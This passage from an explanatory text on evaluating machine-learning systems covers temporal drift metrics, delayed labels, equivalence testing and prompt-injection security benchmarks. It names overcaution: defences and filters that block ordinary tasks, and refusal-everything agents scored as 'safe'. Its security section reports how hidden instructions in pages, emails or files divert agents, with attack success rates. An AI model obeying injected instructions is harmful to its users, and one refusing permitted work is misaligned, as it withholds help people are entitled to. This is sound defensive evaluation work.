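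Indicators like these could warn developers early or help them find a remedy, but they measure learning only indirectly. If a network scores poorly on them but still learns new tasks as well as a newly initialized network, its user is no worse off. Evaluators should therefore still test learning directly.

### Did the system fall behind, or did the data get harder?

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled the sequence of tasks. A deployed system faces whatever changes happen in the world, and next year's data may be harder than this year's.

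*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark of six prediction tasks with dated examples. In one, a model classifies American high-school portraits as male or female. It is trained on photographs from before 1970 and tested on later ones. For comparison, Yao and colleagues also trained models on data from all periods together and tested them on the later periods. The table gives results for ordinary training as accuracy in per cent, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where the figures are AUROC × 100.

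| Task | Training period | Later periods | Later periods, after training on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Deaths in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Topic of news from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Field of research papers from titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

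On five of the six tasks, training on all periods recovered most of the lost performance. Yao and colleagues conclude that harder examples did not cause the drop. But for hospital readmission, the model trained on all periods did four points worse than the one trained only on the past. A reference model like this shows what one way of training achieved, which is not necessarily the best possible result.

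The last column is too high if the merged training data included examples from the later test sets. Those test sets normally contain every example from their years, and the description of this comparison leaves unclear whether the training data included some of them. Yao and colleagues also chose datasets and split dates that produced large drops, so the drops are not typical of what happens to models over time.

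### Four measures of adaptation over time

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle take nearly the opposite view of the same benchmark in *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026). They argue that evaluators often blame a model for failing to adapt when the later data are just harder to classify. To separate these two explanations, they write A(t, τ) for the accuracy at time τ of a model trained on data from time t. Their reference is an oracle, meaning the same method retrained on data from time τ.

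The Temporal Transfer Ratio is the share of the reference accuracy that the older model achieves:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ).

They cap it at 1 in case the older model does better. It resembles the retention ratio but divides by the accuracy attainable at the later time instead of the model's own earlier accuracy.

The Stability Horizon is the longest time after training at which this ratio is still at or above a chosen threshold δ:

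SH_δ(t) = max{h ≥ 0 : g(t, t + h) ≥ δ}.

The Drift Horizon adds up changes in accuracy since training, after subtracting a small allowance ε for random variation each time:

S_0 = 0 and S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε).

It is the first h at which S_h exceeds a limit λ.

The Temporal Adaptation Score compares averages over the next n periods:

TAS_t = [average of A(t, t + k)] / [average of A(t + k, t + k)], for k = 1 to n.

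Suppose a model has 90% accuracy in the year of its training and nobody updates it afterwards.

| Years after training | Older model | Retrained reference | Temporal Transfer Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 90% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 76% | 85% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 54% | 78% | 0.69 |

With δ = 0.8, the Stability Horizon is three years. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.15, the sum reaches 0.04 after one year and 0.16 after two, so the Drift Horizon is two years. The Temporal Adaptation Score is 282/333 = 0.85.

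The same numbers also show how much of the drop comes from not retraining. By the third year, the model has lost 22 points. The reference model has 80% accuracy, ten points below the original 90%, so ten of the 22 points come from data that is harder for this method. The other 12 come from not retraining.

Iovine and colleagues give a real example from the school portraits. Around 1970, one model had about 99% accuracy on photographs from its training period and about 77% on later ones, but its Temporal Adaptation Score was close to 90%. They conclude that accuracy fell mainly because the photographs had become harder to classify, rather than because the model failed to adapt. As further evidence, they plot the features a network extracts from the portraits, and the features for men and women overlap more in later decades.

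If the score is 0.90 and the later accuracy is 77%, the retrained reference must have averaged about 86%. By the same split, about 13 of the 22 lost points come from the lower reference and about nine from the lack of retraining.

However, a reference can be lower because the model had too little training data, even if the photographs are no harder. The whole collection has about 33,000 photographs from 84 years, so a model trained on one year's portraits sees few examples. When Yao and colleagues trained on all years together, accuracy on the later portraits was 94.6%, though overlap with the training data may have inflated it. A good part of the apparent difficulty was probably due to the shortage of training data in each year. Testing one method with different amounts of data from the later years, while keeping the test photographs out of training, could settle this.

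### A perfect score for a method that never works

These measures compare a method with a retrained version of itself. If a method reaches only 10% accuracy every year, its retrained version also reaches 10%, so the Temporal Transfer Ratio and the Temporal Adaptation Score are both a perfect 1. The Stability Horizon extends to the end of the test period, and the method never reaches its Drift Horizon.

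In the satellite-image results, A-GEM comes fairly close to this. It stores old examples to avoid forgetting, but it learned little in the first place. Fine-tuning just continues training on each year's new data. Synaptic Intelligence does the same but penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier. The last column divides later accuracy by 32.8%, the best average same-year accuracy of the six methods Iovine and colleagues tested. They do not use this measure themselves.

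| Method | Later accuracy | Temporal Adaptation Score | Stability Horizon | Drift Horizon | Share of common reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.1% | 0.76 | 5.1 years | 6.4 years | 0.83 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 26.8% | 0.80 | 4.8 years | 6.0 years | 0.82 |
| A-GEM | 6.9% | 0.43 | 1.7 years | 6.3 years | 0.21 |
| Always 10% (imaginary) | 10% | 1 | Whole period | Never reached | 0.30 |

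The Drift Horizon is nearly the same for A-GEM and fine-tuning, although fine-tuning is right about four times as often. The Temporal Adaptation Score and the Stability Horizon differ between the two because A-GEM's accuracy fell far below its own reference, which was already low. If A-GEM had been equally poor every year, these two metrics would not have separated it from fine-tuning.

The Drift Horizon has no reference model. It depends on absolute changes in a model's own accuracy, so it is open to floor effects. If ε is five points, a model that starts at 5% can fall to zero without the sum rising. The formula also doesn't account for the direction of change, so an improvement from 70% to 90% counts as drift.

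The reported averages near six years partly reflect the test's length. Iovine and colleagues could follow each model for at most six years, and they entered a value of 7 if drift had not appeared by then. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten values are 7. Most of the fine-tuned models had therefore not reached any limit when the test ended, which weakens the paper's suggestion that the similar averages show a common limit of around six years, beyond which adaptation stops working. It would be clearer to report how many models showed drift within six years, and when.

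The Stability Horizon can hide a temporary failure. If the ratio is 0.95, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70 in years one to four, a threshold of 0.6 gives a horizon of four years, even though the model was below the threshold in years two and three. An evaluator who wants to know how long a model is safe to use should stop counting at the first failure. Iovine and colleagues' threshold of 0.6 for the satellite images also allows a model to lose up to 40% of the attainable accuracy.

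Even the Temporal Adaptation Score can rank working methods misleadingly. Synaptic Intelligence scores higher than fine-tuning, although its later accuracy is slightly lower, because its own retrained models were weaker. On the school portraits, A-GEM and fine-tuning have the same average score of 96.2%, but later accuracy is 87.2% for A-GEM and 92.4% for fine-tuning.

### Choosing the reference model

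A common reference avoids these problems because every method is held to the same standard. The 32.8% in the last table is a rough reference because it averages over years that may not match the later tests exactly. A better reference would be the best accuracy any method achieved in each year. Yao and colleagues draw a similar line in their charts, based on the best result of any method in the training period. Their line shows how far accuracy has fallen, but not whether the later data are harder, because it includes no results from later years.

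The right reference depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Reference model | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same method, retrained on the new data | Would retraining this system help? | A poor method sets itself a low standard |
| The best of several methods, each trained on the new data | What accuracy was attainable? | All the methods may be weak, or have too little data |
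| A model trained from scratch on old and new data together | Has continued training damaged the learner? | Old data may mislead the reference if the right answers have changed |

A perfect Temporal Adaptation Score is still useful for the method that always scores 10%, because it correctly implies that retraining won't help. But it isn't evidence that the system copes well with change.

Whichever the evaluator chooses, the reference model must not be trained on the test examples, and it should get as much tuning as the system. If the older system often beats the reference, the reference is too weak. Capping the ratio at 1 hides these wins, so the evaluator should report how often the cap applied.

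The shop forecaster's accuracy fell from 88% to 55% when a competitor opened. To find out why, the developers could train several new models on the ten weeks of sales since then and test them on sales they have not seen. If the best model reaches only 57%, the market has probably become harder to predict, though ten weeks may also be too little data to learn from. If it reaches 84%, the sales data contained the information needed for better forecasts, and the forecaster failed to use it.

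### When the right answers arrive late

Iovine and colleagues calculate their measures afterwards, when the right answer to every example is known. In many deployed systems, those answers arrive late. A bank may not find out for a year whether a borrower will repay. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) represents this with inputs X_n that arrive at time n and right answers Y_n that arrive only at time n + l, where the delay l may vary.

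Until then, the bank can watch only the applications and its system's decisions. Suppose the system receives 10,000 applications a month and approves 6,000. In the past, 5% of approved borrowers failed to repay, or 300 a month. Then interest rates rise, and 12% of new borrowers will fail to repay, or 720 a month, although their incomes and debts look the same. The system still approves 6,000 applications a month, with the same confidence scores.

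No amount of monitoring these data would reveal the problem. A fixed system's output depends only on its input, so if the mix of inputs stays the same, the mix of outputs does too, even if the right answers have changed. Such a change in the right answers alone is called concept shift without covariate shift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly says that such methods can detect only changes that affect the inputs.

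*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes a method for tracking changes in the right answers indirectly, without labels. That can work if the inputs change at the same time, as when the rise in interest rates also brings more applicants with large debts. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a benchmark study by Lukats and colleagues confirmed that detectors that don't use labels miss changes in the right answers when the inputs stay the same.

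Monitoring inputs is still worthwhile as an early warning, but it can produce false alarms. For example, a marketing campaign may trigger one by bringing in more young applicants, even if the system assesses them accurately. According to the 2017 paper, each false alarm wastes effort because somebody has to obtain labels to check whether the change matters.

Waiting for labels delays the detection of a change by about as long as the labels take to arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) ran a detector on a stream of 100,000 examples. With immediate labels, the detector usually reacted soon after each change. When labels arrived 10,000 examples late, it detected changes about 10,000 examples later.

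Late labels also affect systems that keep learning. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that common methods for adapting to change assume that labels arrive immediately, and it highlights the ratio between the delay and the speed of the change. If labels take 12 months to arrive and the right answers change every six months, even a system that updates itself perfectly will train on data from conditions that no longer exist, so it will look as though it has stopped learning.

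Comparing a system with two reference models can show how much of its lost accuracy comes from late labels and how much from the learner. Suppose the system has 70% accuracy. A new model trained on the same late labels reaches 72%, and another trained afterwards, with the missing labels included, reaches 88%. About two points of the shortfall then come from the learner and the other 16 from the delay, so getting labels sooner could help much more than improving the training method.

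The bank can get some labels early by checking a random sample of recent borrowers for missed payments after 60 days. Missed payments only partly predict who will default, but they would show a rise within about two months instead of a year. The bank should also plot accuracy by the date of each decision and leave recent months blank until enough results are in. If it plots accuracy by the date labels arrive, the point for this December will describe loans from last December, and the line will stay flat for a year after the system starts to fail.

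## Can a system resist attacks only because it cannot act?

Nobody was trying to make the system fail in the earlier tests, except where some image models were trained on misleading pictures. Security tests add an attacker. Many cover prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an agent will read while working for its user. A robust agent ignores the hidden instruction and carries on with the user's task.

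Evaluators usually count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's task. If the hidden instruction is to change the email address on the user's account, an agent that ignores it passes the test, but so does one that tries to obey and can't find the settings page. The program that always picks option B would also get a perfect security score, because it can't carry out any attacker's task.

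### Ability and attack success

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tested agents in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat software. They combined 97 user tasks with various attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, and reported three figures for each agent:

- task success without attack = user tasks solved / all user tasks
- task success under attack = security cases in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing harmful / all security cases
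- targeted attack success = security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal / all security cases

The table gives results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
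| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Across all ten, the correlation between the first figure and the last is 0.73. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when the hidden instruction has misled them. One attack required two unrelated actions and never succeeded against GPT-4o, although the agent often completed one of them.

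Command R+ scores best on attack success and second best, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the retention ratio. It kept 99% of its task success under attack while GPT-4o kept 73%, but GPT-4o still solved twice as many tasks under attack. Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o, and attacks on it succeeded about a quarter as often, so its low attack success rate is much better evidence of resistance than Command R+'s.

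These models are now old, but the pattern still appears in newer ones. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran a later version of the same benchmark on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Without any added defence, attack success rose with size in the Qwen3 family, from 7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 30% for the 32-billion-parameter one. But ability alone doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. Qwen3.5-9B solved 94% of tasks when not under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 12% of the time. Gemma-4-12B solved fewer tasks (81%), yet attacks on it succeeded 38% of the time.

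### Starting an attack and finishing it

Scoring attempts as well as completions can detect an agent that obeys an attacker but fails to finish the attack. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents using copies of two websites, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. A language model read each record and judged whether the agent had turned away from its user's task. A fixed rule then checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages of 84 test cases.

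| Model | Attacks begun | Attacks completed | Completed as share of begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 72 | 14 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 2 | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 | 3 | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 1 | 5% |

The models had different tools and defensive instructions, so this is not a fair ranking, but all of them began the attacker's task much more often than they completed it. The abstract of a later version of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". Such security would shrink as agents improved, even if nobody weakened their defences.

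The gap may have causes other than incompetence. When Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand, they found that it often became confused and clicked on something irrelevant, but sometimes it dropped the attacker's task and returned to the user's, which is a late form of resistance. The judge's label covers both behaviours, and it may also count an agent that strayed for reasons unrelated to the attack.

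A working defence can also produce a gap between attempted and completed actions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tested a barrier that blocks actions a coding agent has no permission to take. With the barrier on, the model proposed the attacker's action in 34 of 75 runs, but the action took effect in only three. Scoring only attempts would give the defence a 45% failure rate, even though it stopped nearly all of them. If an evaluator counted only completed actions, the agent might simply have been unable to carry them out. Without the barrier, however, the attacker's action took effect in 47 of 75 runs, so the agent was clearly able to carry it out.

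*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any run in which an attack diverts the agent as a success for the attacker, whether or not the agent finishes. This strict rule is sensible for testing a claim that a defence is safe, because the rule's errors mostly count against that claim. It would exaggerate the harm if used to estimate damage.

### What does a perfect defence cost?

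A defence can also make a capable agent unable to act. CapLite, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, makes the model list every action that will change something, such as sending an email or paying a bill, before it reads any outside material. Ordinary code then refuses any action whose recipient, amount or destination does not appear in the user's request. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs, which is 929 attack cases on each of 15 models. (The count leaves out a few cases where the attacker only wants a sentence added to the agent's answer, which CapLite does not prevent.)

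Average task success under attack was 29.0%. The undefended results are needed to tell whether the models, the attacks or the defence were responsible for the other 71%. The table also shows one model, Granite-4.2-8B, with two rival defences.

| Agent | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models, no defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% |
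| Average of 15 models, CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% |
| Granite-4.2-8B, no defence | 75.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| Granite-4.2-8B, CapLite | 27.8% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Granite-4.2-8B, CaMeL | 9.3% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Granite-4.2-8B, DRIFT | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0% |

The models failed about 41% of tasks with no defence and no attacker. Turning on CapLite lowered the success rate by another 31 points without attacks and by 21 points under attack. The drop was smaller under attack because attacks had already lowered the undefended agents' success rate by nine points. The 31-point drop matters more to an operator whose agents rarely meet an attack. CapLite's success rate appears to rise slightly under attack, but the two rates come from different sets, 97 tasks and 949 task-attack pairs, so a one-point difference means little.

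Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor planning by small models. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the plan lacked an action that the task needed. But the same models solved more than twice as many tasks when they could read before deciding, so it seems fairer to attribute the loss to the defence, which requires them to plan before reading.

The test also slightly overstates the loss in success. When CapLite needs a value the user never stated, it asks for confirmation, and nobody in the test replies. CapLite failed 1,046 of the 1,455 runs without an attack, and 123 of those failures involved such a request. If all 123 had succeeded, the success rate would have risen from 28% to about 37%, still well below 59%.

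The models' incompetence mostly does not explain why no attacks succeeded under CapLite. Without CapLite, the same models carried out the attacker's task 2,322 times, and when the researchers removed the checking code on eight of the models, some attacks succeeded on each of the eight. The evidence can be weak for individual models. Gemma-4-E2B completed only six of 929 attacks with no defence, so its drop to zero tells us little about whether CapLite made the difference.

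The Granite rows show why attack success can't be used to rank defences. Three of them have a perfect score of zero, but with DRIFT the agent does almost nothing, although the same model can complete three-quarters of the tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute such zeros to inaction, and flag them when task success is below 10% both with and without attack. This cut-off is arbitrary and favours CapLite. At 15%, they would have had to flag their own CapLite results for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

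### Refusing everything

A chatbot that refuses every request never helps anyone do harm. An evaluator who counts only harmful compliance would give it full marks, just as an agent that stops at once gets full marks for security. The remedy is to send harmless requests too and count how many the system refuses:

- harmful compliance = harmful requests carried out / harmful requests
- wrongful refusal = harmless requests refused / harmless requests

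A system that refuses everything scores 0% and 100%, and one that obeys everything scores 100% and 0%.

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a benchmark called WebTrap Farm. In 160 of its tasks, the user asks a web agent to do something harmful, such as posting a biased statement on a forum. Each is paired with a harmless task that needs the same steps, such as posting a positive statement on the same forum. If the agent fails both, the pair counts as a capability failure and is excluded from the security score. Among the remaining pairs, agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3% of the harmful requests, and those built on Qwen3-VL-30B carried out 58%.

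An agent that refused everything would fail every pair. Its attack success rate would be undefined (0/0) and its task completion rate would be zero, so it could not pass for a safe agent. But the benchmark counts a wrongful refusal as inability, and the two need different remedies. One tested agent, Agent-E, starts with a step that can end a task it considers unsafe or infeasible. It showed the necessary ability on 61% of all tasks, but that rate does not show how many of the others it could have done but declined. Labelling each failed harmless request as "refused" or "tried and failed" would make this clear.

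The choice of harmless requests also matters. Even an overcautious agent will probably post something positive on a forum when asked, because the request is plainly innocent. Requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking for help resetting the password on one's own server, would be a harder test, but people may disagree about whether refusing them was wrong.

Security filters for agents have the same problem. AgentDojo includes a detector that stops the agent whenever it flags a suspected injected instruction. On eight of the models Xu and colleagues tested, the detector cut attack success from 17% to 3%. But in runs without an attack, where every alarm is false, it also cut task success from 47% to 27%.

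### The same action as an ordinary task

The harmless partners in WebTrap Farm also help with hidden instructions and deceptive web pages. If an attack tries to make the agent download a file, the partner task removes the deception and simply asks for the download. Wu and colleagues then compute

attack success = S / (S + D),

where S is the number of successful attacks and D the number that failed although the agent could do the harmless version. Suppose agents V and W each face 100 attacks.

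| Result | Agent V | Agent W |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 20 | 4 |
| Attack fails, harmless version succeeds | 70 | 6 |
| Both fail | 10 | 90 |
| Attack success over all tasks | 20% | 4% |
| Attack success without capability failures | 22% | 40% |

W looks five times safer than V until the evaluator removes the tasks W couldn't do. The correction made less difference in the real results. After it was applied, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against Agent-E and 42% against Skyvern 2.0, a more capable agent. Counting every task, the rates would have been about 12% and 36%. Most of Agent-E's apparent advantage therefore remained after the correction, though some of it had come from being less capable.

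*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for coding agents. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a harmless "capability twin", and a task counts toward the safety score only if the agent passes the twin. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the eligible tasks. Since it could do nearly all the work, its harmless results on the other tasks are unlikely to come from an inability to do them.

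The two rules treat successful attacks differently. Wu and colleagues keep every successful attack, even if the agent would have failed the harmless version, and remove only failed attacks from the denominator. This tends to raise the attack success rate, especially for weak agents. To check how much this mattered, they relabelled the capability failures in extreme ways, and the effects of the model and of the software around it remained statistically significant.

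Neither rule works well for an agent that makes mistakes at random. Suppose an agent tries to follow every hidden instruction but fails at random half the time. Out of 100 attacks, 50 succeed. Of the 50 that fail, the agent completes the harmless version of 25. The first rule gives an attack success rate of 50/75 = 67% and counts 25 defences, although the agent never resisted. Under the second rule, 50 tasks qualify and 25 of those attacks succeed, which gives 50%, the same as the uncorrected figure. Running each harmless version several times would show that the agent is unreliable, not incapable. The 86,496 trials in Feng and colleagues' study work out to four runs of every task and twin for each combination of model and software.

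The harmless version may also be easier. When a user asks for a download, the user states the goal plainly, whereas an agent under attack has to pick up the instruction partway through another task. An agent could therefore complete the harmless download but fail to carry out the attacker's instruction, even if it did not try to resist the attack.

Evaluators also need a version of the test with no attack and no request for the action. Wu and colleagues included pages that asked for something inappropriate, such as a credit card number on a course-selection form, but added no persuasion. On one group of tasks, the agent SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50% of these pages and on 49% of the pages with injected instructions, so its "attack success" there reflects a tendency to fill in every box.

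### Which runs should count?

*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, drops runs in which the agent was too weak to reach the attacker's text, because an agent can't resist an instruction it never saw. But a cautious agent may avoid a suspicious page on purpose, and an evaluator who mistakes this for weakness will discard evidence of a good defence.

Checking what the agent saw can also correct errors in the test. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a reported attack success rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and traced most of it to faulty scoring and attacks that never reached the model. In the repaired test, the model reached the injected text in 41 of 43 cases and followed it in none. It also completed the user's task 72% of the time, so the absence of successful attacks is fairly good evidence that it resisted those particular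 attacks.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports a rate for only the runs in which the agent finished the user's task. This excludes agents that do nothing, but an agent that can do the user's task may not be able to do the attacker's. The rate also omits attacks that succeeded by pulling the agent away from the user's task. In *MobileProbe* (2026), attacks on phone agents succeeded about 85% of the time overall, and more often on tasks the agents had failed. Excluding those tasks would have made the agents look safer than they were.

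An evaluator comparing several agents could use only the actions that all of them can do. V and W would then be judged on the same tasks, but on ten at most, and probably easy ones. The comparison would leave out the long, damaging attacks that only V could complete. An operator deciding which agent to run this month therefore still needs the uncorrected rates, 20% and 4%, because an attack that W fails to complete does less damage than one V completes. The corrected rates matter when the operator plans to put a stronger model inside W.

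## How much data does it take to call performance stable?

Agent W's corrected attack success rate of 40% came from only ten attacks, four of which succeeded. One more or one fewer success would have made it 50% or 30%. Chance affects every comparison of two scores in this way. A robustness test that is too small will usually miss a drop in performance, so performance can look stable when it isn't.

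### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

Suppose a system gets 120 of 200 questions right (60%) in the original condition, and 112 of 200 different questions right (56%) after a change. The standard error of the drop, meaning its typical sampling error, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.24/200 + 0.2464/200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed four points, from about −6 to 14. Zero is inside the interval, so the drop is not statistically significant. But a drop of 13 points is inside it too, and many users would find that unacceptable.

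Smaller tests are even easier to pass. If the system got 12 of 20 questions right before the change and 7 of 20 after it, the 25-point drop would still not be significant. An evaluator who takes a non-significant drop as proof of stability could approve almost any system by asking very few questions.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant.

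AI developers make similar claims when they compress a language model to run it more cheaply. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 public statements that compression had left a model's quality practically unchanged. None of them specified in advance how large a change would count as negligible.

### Testing against a margin

That size is the equivalence margin, the largest change in performance that the evaluator decides in advance to treat as negligible. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. With a margin of five points, the evaluator uses one test to try to reject a fall in accuracy of five points or more, and the other to try to reject a rise that large. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if both succeed. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90%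 confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and 5 points.

Combined with an ordinary test for a difference, the method has four possible outcomes.

| Observed drop | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | −2.6 to 4.6 | Any change is negligible |
| 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | 1.2 to 4.8 | A real drop, but a negligible one |
| 12 points | 8 to 16 | 7.2 to 16.8 | A real drop that matters |
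| 4 points | −4.1 to 12.1 | −5.7 to 13.7 | Undecided |

The last row is the 200-question test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has real cases of the second outcome. Four of the 12 models tested did significantly better in one language than the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 were equivalent within the ten-point margin.

No formula can supply the margin. Tomek and colleagues say it depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result, and they ask researchers to state and justify it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. This is a poor fallback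 for a robustness claim, because smaller tests get wider margins. With 200 separate questions per condition, the margin would be about 14 points.

The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the results, because the choice of margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the prediction error of five versions of a language model in pairs. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

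### How many questions?

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, uses this formula for the number of cases in each group:

n = 2 · (z_α + z_{β/2})² · p(1 − p) / m².

Here p is the true success rate in both groups and m the margin. α is the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence when the true change is as large as the margin, and β is the risk of failing to show equivalence when nothing has changed. The z values come from the normal distribution. For α = 5% and β = 20% (80% power) they are 1.645 and 1.282. With a true accuracy of 60% in both conditions and a margin of five points,

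n = 2 × 8.564 × 0.24 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,645,

or about 1,650 questions per condition. The formula also reproduces a worked example from UC Davis Health, which needs 219 patients per group for a success rate of 85% and a margin of ten points.

One can check the answer by working backwards. With 1,650 questions per condition, the standard error of the drop is 1.71 points, so the 90% interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the observed value. The interval fits inside the margin only if the observed change is less than about 2.2 points, or 1.29 standard errors. If true performance hasn't changed, this happens 80% of the time.

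The number of questions needed rises steeply as the margin narrows. A ten-point margin requires about 410 questions per condition, while a two-point margin requires about 10,300. A small real drop in accuracy also raises the number. If accuracy falls by two points and the margin is five, the evaluator needs about 3,300 questions per condition for the same chance of success.

An evaluator who cares only about drops can use a non-inferiority test, which leaves out the test against a rise. About 1,190 questions per condition are enough for it. An unexpected rise is still worth investigating, since leaked answers could cause one.

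### Asking the same questions in both conditions

All these counts assume different questions in each condition. Some of the difference between the two scores then comes from one set happening to be harder. An evaluator can remove that source of error by testing the same questions, or matched versions of them, in both conditions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing models wherever practicable. (This is Evan Miller of Anthropic, not the Miller of *Accuracy on the Line*.)

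With paired questions, the standard error depends on how many results change:

SE = √((q − δ²)/n),

where q is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction and δ is the drop. Suppose that in the 200-question test, 20 results had gone from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The drop is still four points and q is 16%, but the standard error falls from 4.9 points to 2.8. The 90% interval narrows to between −0.6 and 8.6 points, which is better but still too wide for a five-point margin.

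When there is no true drop, the number of questions needed is (z_α + z_{β/2})² · q / m².

| Results that change | Questions needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 10% | 343 |
| 20% | 686 |
| 30% | 1,028 |
| 48% (no link between the two results) | 1,645 |

Pairing would not reduce the uncertainty for System G, whose results changed on 50 of 100 questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a more typical example, a compressed model with about 50% accuracy whose results changed on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing in that case would overstate the uncertainty of the drop in accuracy by a factor of about 2.2.

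Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same questions. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of changed results was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Most of the tests were too small to show either a significant difference in accuracy or equivalence within two points. This was true of 69% of comparisons in the older group of models and 78% in the newer group.

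Singh also publishes tables of how many questions such a comparison needs, including 2,164 for the MMLU benchmark with a two-point margin. These counts are too low to give the stated 80% power, because the formula uses z_β (0.84) where Lakens and Sealed Envelope use z_{β/2} (1.28). With these counts, an unchanged model would pass the two tests only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% on MMLU would take about 3,000 questions.

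To make tests cheaper, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. This works for detecting a decline, but it changes what the margin means. If the results on half the questions never change and the evaluator removes those questions, a two-point drop in accuracy becomes a four-point drop. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy on the remaining questions no longer shows how well the system does the whole task.

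### A useless system passes most easily

The constant-answer program gets the same result on every reworded question, so q is zero and the paired interval has no width. It passes with any margin and any number of questions. Even with separate questions, equivalence is cheapest to show at the extremes. A system with 1% accuracy needs only about 68 questions per condition for a five-point margin, and so does one with 99%. (The normal approximation is rough at these extremes.)

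Before clinical researchers test whether a new drug is as good as a standard one, they need evidence that the standard drug beats a placebo. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin should be smaller than the lower 95% confidence limit of that advantage. In a robustness test, guessing can take the place of the placebo. System C scored 28% on 400 questions against a chance level of 25%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Its advantage over guessing could therefore be as low as −1.4 points, so no margin would be small enough. The evaluator also has to set a minimum score.

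### Related questions and repeated runs

Counting questions overstates the evidence if the questions come in groups. Suppose the 200 questions are about 40 passages, five per passage, and a system that misunderstands a passage gets all five wrong. The test then gives only 40 independent results, and the standard error of a 60% score is 7.7 points instead of 3.5.

Real groups are usually less extreme. Miller handles them with clustered standard errors, which for paired questions are

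SE = (1/n) · √(Σ_c (Σ_i (d_{c,i} − d̄))²),

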